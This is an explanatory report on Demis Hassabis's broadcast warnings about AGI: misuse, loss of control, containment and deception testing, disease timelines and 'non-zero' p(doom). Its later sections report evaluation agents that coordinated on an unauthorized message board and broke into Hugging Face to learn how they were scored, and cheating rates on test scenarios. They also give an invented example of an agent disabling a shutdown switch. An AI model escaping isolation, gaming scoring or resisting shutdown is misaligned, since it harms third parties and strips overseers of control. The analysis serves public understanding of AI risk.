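# Demis Hassabis on the dangers of AGI: his broadcast interviews since the 2024 Nobel Prize

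## Hassabis, the 2024 Nobel Prizes and his earlier statements on AI danger

Demis Hassabis (born in London in 1976) is a British artificial intelligence researcher. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, is one of the frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. In October 2024 Hassabis won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In television, podcast and stage interviews since then, he has told large audiences that the technology his company is working towards could be catastrophic, but that people should keep building it. Other AI pioneers, chiefly Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give similar warnings from outside the companies.

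Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks, though people who forecast its arrival define it differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Hassabis requires it to be capable of original science. *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*, a TIME magazine profile (Perrigo, 2025), describes the kind of test he has in mind, such as whether a system could arrive at general relativity knowing only what Einstein knew, or come up with an important new mathematical hypothesis as well as settle an old one.

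Warnings about AGI also conflate several harms. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of institutions. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or humanity permanently losing control over its future. Misuse is harm done by people who use a capable system for bad ends, such as terrorists who make a virus with it. Hassabis usually calls these people "bad actors". Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that nobody can reliably correct or stop. Misuse and loss of control need different remedies, because keeping a model away from terrorists doesn't prevent the model itself from going wrong, and even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous if a terrorist has it.

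### DeepMind, Google and AlphaFold

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) described DeepMind at its start in 2010 as a research lab for building AGI, with games as its testing ground. In a conversation at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he recalled that the pitch was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The early programs learned by reinforcement learning, playing a game millions of times and strengthening whatever choices had led to points or wins. In March 2016 one of them, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, about a decade earlier than forecasters had expected.

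By then Google owned the company, which it had bought in 2014 for about $500 million, according to TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). Hassabis had turned down more money from Facebook, partly because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical "red lines", including a ban on military use. The founders also wanted talent and computing power that they could not otherwise afford. Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the scouting trip to London, recalled that Hassabis was already concerned about the technology's long-term effects on society when they first spoke.

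Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize for work on predicting the structures of proteins, a much narrower problem than AGI. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape governs what a protein does. Chemists had known since 1961 that the sequence of amino acids fixes the shape, but they could not predict the shape from the sequence. Even a chain of 100 amino acids could in theory fold in 10<sup>47</sup> ways, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. Researchers had to determine structures by X-ray crystallography, which often took great effort, and had completed about 200,000. From 1994 they also ran a contest, CASP, in which teams predicted structures that experimenters had just determined and kept secret. The best entries reached 40 per cent accuracy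 until 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaFold reached almost 60. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper then led a redesign. AlphaFold2 compares a protein's sequence with similar ones, often from other species, and looks for pairs of amino acids that have changed together during evolution, a sign that they interact in the folded protein. It uses these pairs to estimate how close the amino acids lie to one another, builds a structure, refines it over repeated cycles and estimates how reliable the result is. In the 2020 contest it did almost as well as crystallography in most cases. The team then predicted the structures of nearly all the 200 million known proteins, and by the time of the prize more than two million people had used the tool, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024). Hassabis and Jumper each received a quarter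 of the award, and the other half went to David Baker, who designs proteins that do not exist in nature.

The prize honoured a scientific result and did not endorse anyone's forecasts about AGI. AlphaFold is Hassabis's best example of what AI can do for people, but it is awkward in one respect, because it delivered its benefits without being general. Hassabis made this point himself later that October in an Axios interview, *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, when he said that we "don't have to wait" for AGI because existing AI could already transform drug discovery.

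### Two laureates in one week

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the chemistry prize on 9 October 2024, a day after it gave the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. These are programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Hinton's contribution, according to the Academy's *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), was the Boltzmann machine, a network that uses statistical physics to learn the characteristic features of a set of data.

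Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto whose research since the 1980s helped make neural networks the basis of modern AI. He left Google in 2023 and has warned ever since that AI systems may escape human control. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In 2023, Bengio signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

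In Hinton's first interview as a laureate, Adam Smith telephoned him for the Nobel Prize website and asked what could allay the fears he had voiced in public. In the transcript, the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton replied that he had no simple recipe. He said everyone knows that the answer to climate change is to stop burning carbon, but people have much less idea of what will happen with AI or what to do about it. He spoke of the "existential threat" of systems "getting out of control and taking over", and wanted governments to force large companies to spend far more on safety research. In Hassabis's first interview, a day later, Smith asked about AlphaFold, the working environment at Google DeepMind, and whether it mattered that a private company had done the research. In that transcript, the Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), Hassabis talked about AI as a tool for scientists,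 and danger did not come up. Much of the contrast comes from Smith's questions, which followed each man's reputation. When Hassabis came to Stockholm in December, the website's interviewer did ask about his biggest concerns.

### What Hassabis had said before the prize

Hassabis was already warning about AI in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). TIME published the interview the following January. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, reversing an old Facebook motto about releasing products first and repairing the damage later. He thought AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he compared some people in the field to experimentalists who do not realise they are "holding dangerous material". He also looked forward to "radical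 abundance", his phrase for a future in which AGI has removed most material scarcity, and said as many people as possible should share the wealth.

DeepMind had faced a small version of the problem that same year. Its researchers had found that many leading language models were trained inefficiently, and had worked out how to get more capability from the same computing power. An internal ethics board discussed whether publishing this result, known as Chinchilla, would help less scrupulous companies release stronger models without firm limits on their behaviour. DeepMind published it, and one reason Hassabis gave TIME was that "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been true, but any lab in a race could use the same reason to justify almost any step. He added that the industry might soon have to stop publishing openly, since "freeloaders", some of them nation states, were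 reading everything and contributing nothing.

When the pause letter came out in the spring of 2023, Hassabis refused to sign. He argued that a six-month halt would bind only the people who agreed to it, and that nobody could have monitored it. Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported its publication on 30 May. Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis are the first three signatories, in that order, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

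The one-sentence statement gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about, so people building AGI and people who wanted them to pause could all sign it. Hassabis later said that he had thought long and hard about signing and would have liked an extra sentence on AI's benefits. He signed because some prominent people, including LeCun, were dismissing the danger, and he wanted credible scientists on record that a risk of catastrophe existed even though no one could say how large it was. Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio all hold that extinction is a possibility governments should take seriously, so their disagreement must be about other questions.

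Hassabis was more specific in October 2023, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety. He told the Guardian that the world should treat AI's risks as seriously as climate change, citing help with making biological weapons and an existential threat from superintelligent systems. He suggested that oversight could begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. He said, however, that he was not in the pessimistic camp. He had also discussed AI on the CBS programme 60 Minutes earlier that year.

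Hassabis gave his fullest account before the prize in August 2024, in Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024), an episode of a podcast hosted by the mathematician Hannah Fry. Although the company commissions the podcast, he was frank about what researchers could not yet do. He said that isolating a system from the outside world, together with ordinary computer security, might contain the intermediate systems to come, but that nobody knew how to contain an AGI cleverer than its makers. He expected better ideas by the time they were needed, perhaps with AI tools monitoring the next generation of AI. He most wanted to test for deception, because a system that can deceive its testers makes every other safety test unreliable.

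Hassabis was firmer on misuse. A company can cut off a user who abuses a model it controls, but it cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download. He called such a release a "one-way door", and suggested that labs might openly release only models about a year behind the frontier. He favoured an international research project for the final few years of work on AGI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

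Hassabis then told Fry that some very famous people saw no risk and people like Hinton saw a lot, and said, "I'm in the middle." That is fair as a description of how likely disaster is, or how gloomy one should be about it, but misleading about whether the danger is real. He had signed the same one-sentence statement on that question as Hinton, and he thought the claim that there was nothing to worry about was "pretty crazy".

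### Whether the prize changed his position

The Nobel Prize certainly helped Hassabis to be heard. TIME had called its 2022 conversation with him a rare interview. Within days of the prize announcement, 60 Minutes presented him and Geoffrey Hinton together in CBS News' *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis win Nobel Prizes*. *Winner of Nobel Prize in chemistry describes how his work could transform lives*, a segment by Nawaz and Merchant, brought an interview about his research to American public television. The following April, TIME put him on its list of the year's most influential people. The prize was not the only reason for the attention, since public interest in AI was growing fast and Google was moving more of its AI teams under him that same month. Hinton planned to use his own new standing to support his warnings about AI. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said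 of the prize in the University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*.

Hassabis's message stayed largely the same as his audience grew. In August 2024 he told Fry that people overrated AI in the short term and underrated AGI, and in October he told Axios the same. In August he also wanted "nimble" regulation that would start by updating existing rules in fields such as health and transport. On 7 December he and Hinton both called for regulation at a news conference in Stockholm, where Dawn reported Hassabis recommending "fast and nimble" rules that built on those for healthcare and transport. Hinton said there that he wished he had thought about safety earlier. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (February 2025), Hassabis repeated that any answer had to be international, though he had no detailed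 plan for achieving that. When Perrigo profiled him that spring, he still divided the danger into misuse and AI systems acting on their own, and he still opposed giving away the most powerful models.

The only clear break with an earlier commitment is on military use. By April 2025, the ban that Hassabis had obtained from Google in 2014 was gone, and Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including Israel's. Hassabis denied having traded the principle for access to Google's computers. He said that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could take it for granted any longer that democratic values would win. Perrigo traces the loss of the ban to a series of corporate restructurings after the sale to Google, so the Nobel Prize is an unlikely cause.

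## The 60 Minutes interview of April 2025

On 20 April 2025 CBS broadcast a segment on Hassabis on 60 Minutes, a news programme with one of the largest audiences in American television. The correspondent Scott Pelley interviewed him in London, in the room where the two had talked in 2023. CBS's online video, 60 Minutes' *What's next for AI at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence lab* (2025), lasts 14 minutes. CBS showed the segment again on 3 August, alongside a longer report on egg freezing, in the 60 Minutes episode *Demis Hassabis and Freezing the Biological Clock* (2025).

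Pelley's introduction and the first exchange are quoted from the transcript. The other quotations below come from CBS News' write-up, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, and from news reports about the broadcast. The write-up paraphrases some of Hassabis's answers, especially those about danger. It also groups his answers by topic, so the order of the middle of the broadcast is less certain than that of its opening and close.

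### From the introduction to "radical abundance"

Pelley began by telling viewers that Hassabis had celebrated his Nobel Prize by playing poker with a world chess champion. He then called Hassabis "a genius who may hold the cards of our future". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to “radical abundance”* (2025) reprinted this opening from CBS's transcript. Pelley said Hassabis and others were chasing "a silicon intellect as versatile as a human but with superhuman speed and knowledge". That is a higher bar than the usual meaning of AGI, which only requires a system to match people.

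In his first answer, Hassabis said that since childhood he had wanted to understand the biggest questions, such as the nature of consciousness and of reality, and that he saw AI as "the ultimate tool for advancing human knowledge". Pelley asked whether AI was moving faster than he had imagined two years before. "It's moving incredibly fast," Hassabis replied. He thought the field was on "some kind of exponential curve of improvement", and that its success was attracting money and talent that sped it up further. He didn't specify what was growing exponentially in the answer that CBS quoted, so the remark is better read as a description of the pace than as a measurement.

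Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. When Pelley asked what 2030 would look like, Hassabis described a system that "really understands everything around you" and forms part of everyday life. 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind on what's next for Gemini, AGI, and AI self-awareness* reproduced the reply. VentureBeat (2025) reported the forecast as AGI by 2030 at the earliest. He has since shortened the estimate.

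Pelley also tried Project Astra, a Google DeepMind assistant that takes in its surroundings through a camera and talks about them. It is unrelated to OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra models. The app greeted him with "Hello, Scott. It's nice to see you again", which 9to5Google took as a sign that this version remembered earlier conversations, a feature Google's public product then lacked. It identified paintings that the 60 Minutes team had picked, and made up a story about the woman in Edward Hopper's "Automat", whom it named Eleanor and described as melancholy. The team also tried a version built into glasses. Pelley said in his narration that Google was training its Gemini model to act in the world, for instance by booking tickets and shopping online. Robots at DeepMind followed indirect instructions, such as finding the block whose colour comes from mixing yellow and blue. Hassabis predicted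 "a breakthrough moment in the next couple of years", perhaps with humanoid robots that do useful work.

Hassabis admitted that the systems often surprise him. He said his team has theories about what a new system will be able to do, but much of what it learns depends on the data, and "we don't program that in." CBS's writers said that the programs go out onto the internet for months and come back with unexpected skills, which is misleading. Developers gather text, images and video, and computers in a data centre then adjust the network's connections to fit that material. The results can still surprise developers, because they choose the design and the data but don't specify what the network will learn. This matters for the dangers Hassabis raised later, because it is hard to set limits in advance on abilities that nobody predicted.

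Pelley asked whether DeepMind was working on a system that would be self-aware. Hassabis said that none of today's systems felt self-aware or conscious to him, but that self-awareness was possible in theory. It was "not explicitly" a goal, he said, though "it may happen implicitly", because a useful system has to understand itself and other people. He advised building intelligent tools first, using them to advance neuroscience, and only then thinking about crossing that threshold. This advice doesn't fit well with his view that self-awareness may happen implicitly, because a company can't postpone a step that it might take by accident.

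He also explained why such a step would be hard to recognise. He said people regard each other as conscious because they behave alike and have the same kind of brain. A machine that acted exactly like a person would still not have the same kind of brain, so it might not have the same experience.

Hassabis said current AI systems lacked imagination. He compared them to "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there" and said they could not yet come up with a new question, conjecture or hypothesis. That answer is now out of date. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes.

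Hassabis then turned to the benefits of AI. Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) quoted him as saying that AlphaFold had done "a billion years of PhD time" in one year. The figure allows about five years, the length of a doctorate, for each of 200 million proteins. He said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He thought the end of disease was within reach, and said AI could also bring "radical abundance".

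### The passage on danger

CBS began its account of the risks by reporting that Hassabis thinks AI needs guardrails, which it defined as safety limits built into the system. It reported, in its own words, that one of his main fears is that bad actors will use AI for harmful ends. It added that this is already happening with some systems, but it is unclear whether that claim came from Hassabis or CBS.

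His other main fear was losing control of AI as it becomes more autonomous and powerful. CBS's writers paraphrased this too, but Business Today quoted him asking, "Can we make sure that we can keep control of the systems?" He then asked whether they would be "aligned with our values" and stay within their guardrails. He did not tell viewers that Google DeepMind had an answer, and the year before he had told Hannah Fry that nobody knew how to contain an AGI cleverer than its makers.

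Hassabis's wording is least certain on competition. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that one of his big worries was the race for AI dominance becoming "a race to the bottom for safety", meaning that each company would cut its safety work because its rivals might. CBS did not use that phrase and reported only "a concern" that competing companies may not make safety a priority. The phrase may have been Pelley's, so it should not count as a verbatim quotation from Hassabis. The worry itself is almost certainly his, since he had talked about the hazards of racing two months earlier, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business attributed the same "race to the bottom" worry to him in June 2026.

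His remedy was for the leading companies and countries to coordinate. CBS paraphrased this too, and VentureBeat added that he wanted international cooperation because AI will affect every country and culture. The published accounts of the CBS interview don't include the pessimism about cooperation he had expressed in February, when he told Axios to "just look at climate", where he saw less cooperation than before. That month the United States and Britain had refused to sign a statement on AI safety at a summit in Paris, though critics already thought it too weak because it had no enforceable commitments.

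The only part of the passage that CBS quoted at any length is about morality. Hassabis said AI systems "learn by demonstration" and "learn by teaching". He wanted developers to give them "a value system and a guidance, and some guardrails around that", and compared this to teaching a child.

About 150 of the 1,000 words in CBS's write-up are about the dangers. The same share of the broadcast would be two minutes, though the proportions on air may have been different. According to VentureBeat, the segment closed with wider reflections on knowledge, consciousness and the meaning of life, and with Hassabis saying that the world needs "new great philosophers" to understand the implications of AI.

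This does not show that Hassabis played the dangers down, because Pelley chose the questions and CBS's editors chose which answers to keep. In its advance notice, CBS described a pioneer discussing his effort to develop AGI. It did not mention risk there or in its descriptions of the online video and the August repeat. CBS also wrote the transcript's headline, which was about ending disease and "radical abundance" and left out half of what Hassabis said about AGI.

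### Whether disease could end within a decade

Hassabis seems to have made two different claims about disease. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", which gives no date. When Pelley then asked him directly about the end of disease, he replied, "I think that's within reach," and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Business Today's headline included the ten-year timeframe but omitted the "maybe".

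If by "within reach" Hassabis meant that scientists might have the tools to design a treatment for most diseases by about 2035, the claim is very ambitious but not absurd. Many viewers will have understood him to mean that doctors will be able to cure any disease by then, which is very unlikely.

His argument rested on AlphaFold. Designing a drug in weeks "sounds incredible today", he told Pelley, but people used to think the same about predicting protein structures. He was right that experts can be too pessimistic, but protein structure was an unusually convenient problem, as Transformer, a publication that covers AI, argued in August 2026. DeepMind could train on a large public collection of structures in a standard format. It knew exactly what the program had to produce, and laboratories already had ways of checking the result. Cancer has none of these advantages. It is more than 200 diseases,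 the treatment could be anything from a small molecule to living cells, and much of the data researchers would need does not exist yet.

Some of that data is slow to gather, however clever the analyst is. Researchers have to kill a tumour cell to see what is inside it, so they can't watch the same cell develop resistance to a drug. A tumour also sends signals to other organs before it spreads, which a dish of cultured cells can't reproduce. Old laboratory records are plentiful but messy, and the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone can clean them all up. Robots might one day run the experiments, but handling a mouse pup is much harder than recognising a green block. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biological research, where a technician constantly adjusts to faint signals.

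Patients also take time to get better or worse. Hassabis said it takes ten years to "design" a drug, but that figure usually covers the whole route from laboratory to approval, including years of human trials. AI can shorten the design stage without shortening the trials by much. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out that making a drug more likely to work does not make it faster to prove that it works. If a trial starts in 2027 and has to show that patients stay in remission for five years, it can't finish before 2032, and a new drug normally has to go through several stages of trials.

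Believers in superintelligence reply that a much cleverer system would design better experiments and need fewer measurements. It might also find biomarkers, such as a substance in the blood that shows early whether a treatment is working, so that trials could finish sooner. This is the best reason to think that progress will be faster in the next ten years than in the last ten. But to confirm that a biomarker predicts survival, researchers need results from trials that run at today's speed.

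Isomorphic Labs, which split off from DeepMind in 2021 and which Hassabis also runs, is working on the problem. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company says that on the hardest cases its software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a drug molecule and a protein fit together. Despite this progress in design, Isomorphic was still preparing in October 2026 to apply for its first human trial, which it hoped to start by the end of the year, about 20 months into Hassabis's ten-year timeline. In February 2026 he gave Fortune (2026) a looser timeline, saying the world would be in a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years.

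People who make drugs or sell AI disagree about how much has changed so far. In March, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported that David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, found AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years, which is close to what Hassabis told Pelley. Weeks earlier he had conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". When Transformer reviewed the field that August, no drug that its makers described as AI-discovered had reached the market. Eric Kelsic, whose company Dyno Therapeutics uses AI, gave Transformer perhaps the fairest forecast, that AI will not cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

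The date matters because a cure is one of the main benefits people weigh against the danger. In *AI and Cancer*, an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, the physician Emilia Javorsky argued that companies use a false promise of a cure to justify an unrestrained race for profit, since anyone who wants to slow down then seems to be blocking the cure. Emma Pierson, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has more reason than most to want a cure soon, because she carries a mutation that gives her a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she wrote that she would still rather wait. She did not expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it, and she wrote that most of the AI experts in a survey she had advised also expected slower progress than the heads of the labs do.

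### Whether developers can teach an AI good values

Hassabis's comparison with a child is right in one respect, because a modern AI system forms habits from examples and rewards, much as a child does. Developers train it on good answers and reward the responses they prefer, rather than writing its values into it line by line. Hassabis also asked for guardrails around the values, so he was not claiming that good teaching would be enough.

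When a child learns to share a toy at home, adults expect the lesson to carry over to school, because children have feelings and social instincts that their parents did not have to supply. A neural network starts without these, so its developers can't count on the same thing. It may learn the rule they intended or a narrower one that fits the same examples, and the two can look identical until the system meets an unfamiliar situation.

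Hassabis says these systems learn skills that nobody programmed into them. They could learn unintended values in the same way. A system more autonomous and powerful than any before it will regularly face situations its developers didn't anticipate, and the values it was taught will have to hold there without having been tested.

When discussing consciousness, Hassabis told Pelley that a machine could behave exactly like a person without having the same experience. Similarly, a machine could behave exactly like a well-brought-up child without having the same values, because it had learned what its testers wanted to see. Hassabis told Fry in 2024 that deception was what he most wanted to test for. Until those tests exist, nobody can be sure whether a model has learned the values or only how to appear to have them.

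## What he fears, how likely he thinks it is and how soon

Hassabis named misuse and loss of control as risks to 60 Minutes in April 2025, to TIME a week later and to CNN in June. Eadicicco and Stewart's *Google's DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about* quotes him telling CNN's Anna Stewart at the SXSW festival in London that "Both of those risks are important, challenging ones." The article says misuse concerned him most, but in his longer answers he treats the two as equally hard. He refuses to put a number on how likely disaster is. He is more willing to say when AGI will arrive, though his answer has changed several times.

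### Misuse

In Perrigo's interview for TIME, Hassabis called AI a "dual purpose technology", meaning that bad actors can repurpose the tools scientists use to do good. He wanted to give access to people who would cure terrible diseases and withhold it from malicious users, from individuals up to "rogue nations". He called this balance "a really hard conundrum to solve", and used nearly the same words with CNN.

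As an example, he told Perrigo that people looking for cures "could end up finding toxins with those same systems" if someone inverted the system's goals. A program that helps chemists design medicines has to predict which molecules would harm a patient, so that the chemists can discard them. Someone who wanted a weapon could use the same predictions to pick out the harmful molecules, but would still have to make the substance, store it and spread it. How much AI adds to the danger depends on which of those steps was stopping the attacker. A lone amateur may need help with all of them, while a state with its own chemists and factories needs less help but could do far more damage with it.

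In a loose sense, misuse is already common. Eadicicco and Stewart mention deepfake pornography and an FBI warning from May 2025 that hackers had used AI-generated voice messages to impersonate American officials, but neither kind of misuse is a catastrophe. To count as the event Hassabis fears, an attack would have to kill on a huge scale or bring down institutions, and investigators would have to show that the attackers needed AI. That would be hard to prove if they had also read textbooks and hired a chemist, so people could still be arguing about whether AI was to blame long after an attack.

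Misuse could also do harm before AGI arrives. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a newsletter's summary of an interview he gave to Semafor, lists biological and nuclear risks as arriving first. That order is plausible because AlphaFold was useful without being general, and a system good at only one dangerous task could likewise be harmful.

### Loss of control

Hassabis told Perrigo that the other danger was "risk from the technology itself" as it becomes more autonomous. He asked how people could stay in charge of such systems, understand what they are doing, and set guardrails that are "not movable by very highly capable systems that are self improving". The last condition is the hardest to meet because many of the limits on an AI system are themselves software. A system that writes excellent code and has access to the computers it runs on may be able to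 change them.

In a video interview that Wired (2025) released on 3 June, Hassabis worried that "the first AI systems" might have the wrong values or be unsafe. He didn't explain there why the first ones matter so much. One likely reason is that developers will use them to help build the next ones, so a fault could spread before anyone finds it.

Hassabis gave Perrigo no example of losing control, and returned to toxins when pressed for a worst case. In an example invented for this report, a company tells an AI agent to keep a data centre running. The agent works out that most interruptions come from engineers switching machines off, so it disables the switch. It has acted against its operators' intentions, but if the engineers restore the switch that afternoon, this is only a serious malfunction. They have lost control if they can't restore it, or if the agent undoes every repair. Even then,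 the damage might be limited to one building. The loss is existential only if it is permanent and extends to humanity's future as a whole.

This definition leaves some intermediate cases open to argument. Operators might be able to stop a system but be unwilling to accept the consequences, for example because hospitals depend on it. They might also believe they are in control because the system has hidden what it is doing. Hassabis's demand that people be able to interpret these systems covers the second case. The first depends more on how much society hands over to AI than on any particular model.

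### What happened in 2026

When Hassabis gave the TIME and CNN interviews, the evidence for loss of control came mostly from theory and small experiments. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

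The break-in meets the first half of the definition of loss of control, since the agents attacked a real company that OpenAI had not meant them to attack. It only partly meets the second half, because OpenAI's limits failed during the attack but there is no sign that the agents put themselves permanently beyond correction. The attack also happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, in which developers ask agents to find ways into computers. The agents were doing the kind of task they had been assigned, though far outside its bounds, which is less strange than starting to hack during an unrelated job.

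Even so, the incident counts against the hope Hassabis described to Hannah Fry in 2024 that isolation and ordinary computer security might be enough to contain the systems that come before AGI. The agents of July 2026 were such systems by his own definition, and isolation did not contain them. The incident is also evidence about misuse, because if agents can break into a company without being told to, a criminal who had them could presumably tell them to do it. But keeping the agents away from bad actors would not have prevented this attack, because they were in the hands of the company that made them.

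Gray Swan, a security company, has tested for a milder form of the same behaviour, cheating on assigned tasks. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in early December 2026, covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, the worst result Gray Swan reported.

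The figures show that some widely used agents, including one from Hassabis's company, break the rules of a task more often than not under some conditions. The scenarios were built to reveal cheating, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use, and an agent that cheats on a task has not escaped human control. Some agents cheat less than others, so developers can evidently reduce the problem. A low rate is less reassuring if a model can detect that it is being tested.

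### Where the remedies conflict

Hassabis favours letting fewer people have the most capable models, to reduce misuse. The argument for this is strong, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. He told Perrigo that openly released models were "pretty good" and that the whole world could use them for anything.

Restricting access also keeps out people who might find faults. Researchers who have downloaded a model can examine its internal workings, retrain it and publish the results without asking anyone. If they can only send questions to a company's servers, they see little beyond the answers, and the company can cut off their access. Outsiders with full access are among the people most likely to expose a model that behaves well only in front of its testers, if that is the danger. METR could hardly have counted the agents on an unsanctioned message board just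 by chatting with the finished model.

A compromise is to give a few vetted outsiders full access. In a November 2026 conversation with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman for the podcast *Masters of Scale*, Hassabis called for professional third-party evaluation and for labs to attack one another's systems to find weaknesses, according to a Chinese summary, 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕* (2026). This would recover much of the scrutiny without giving models to terrorists. But if the companies choose the evaluators, they can avoid the ones who would embarrass them.

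Training raises a similar difficulty, because a model has to refuse some instructions to prevent misuse but accept correction to prevent loss of control, even when it has learned to prefer something else. Developers usually try to do both by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests from users but never resist its developers' attempts to retrain it or switch it off. This depends on the model being able to tell who is giving the order, and on the people with the final say not being bad actors themselves. Hassabis counts states among the bad actors, and a state may be able to steal a model or take over the company that runs it.

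### Why he ranks job losses lower

A week before the CNN interview, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Hassabis was less worried. "Usually what happens is new, even better jobs arrive," he told Stewart, but added, "we'll see if that happens this time". He expected a great deal of change and said society would have to find a way to share the extra wealth.

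He separated two periods more clearly when he talked to Perrigo. He thought that in the next few years people would manage teams of AI agents that did the mundane work, but would still supply the ideas and write the final version. Once AGI could do most things, he thought, the comparison with earlier technologies would stop working and two questions would remain: whether people can distribute the gains fairly, and what would give their lives meaning. He wanted economists to do more on the first and philosophers on the second. He admitted that he had not spent much time on how the redistribution would happen.

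Unemployment and extinction are hard to separate, even if it is reasonable to rank unemployment lower because a government can pay people who have lost their jobs. Perrigo pointed out that citizens in the West won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. Hassabis replied "Maybe" and suggested that something better than democracy might replace it. If Perrigo is right, mass unemployment could leave most people unable to correct whoever controls the AI. That would be a loss of control over humanity's future even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

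### "Non-zero"

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Hassabis discussed his with Mike Allen of Axios in December 2025. According to TeamDay's summary of the interview, *How Demis Hassabis Sees the Path to AGI*, he said it was "non-zero" and called precise percentages "nonsense because no one knows". He added that if the risk is not zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that".

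On BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024, Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. This was his personal judgement, not a calculation, so it does not prove that Hassabis could know the probability either. But listeners can judge from it roughly how worried Hinton is, which they cannot do for Hassabis from "non-zero".

The word covers both a risk of 0.1 per cent and one of 20 per cent, which could justify opposite policies. Suppose that delaying AGI by a year would give researchers time to reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that AGI would prevent a quarter of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year. The delay would then result in about 15 million deaths that AGI would have prevented.

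- **If the risk is 0.1 per cent**, the expected loss among the 8 billion people alive is 8 million. Removing a tenth of it saves 800,000 lives, so the delay costs almost 19 times as many lives as it saves.
- **If the risk is 20 per cent**, the expected loss is 1.6 billion. Removing a tenth of it saves 160 million lives, more than ten times as many as the delay costs.

The harms and benefits of a year's delay balance at a risk of just under 2 per cent. The assumptions are invented, so others may put the balance point elsewhere. It will be far lower for people who also count future generations, and higher for people who think a year's delay would achieve little. But any assumptions of this kind give some balance point, and Hassabis's "non-zero" risk could be above or below it. His conclusion that the risk deserves significant resources holds at both 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent, so it doesn't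 settle whether anyone should slow down.

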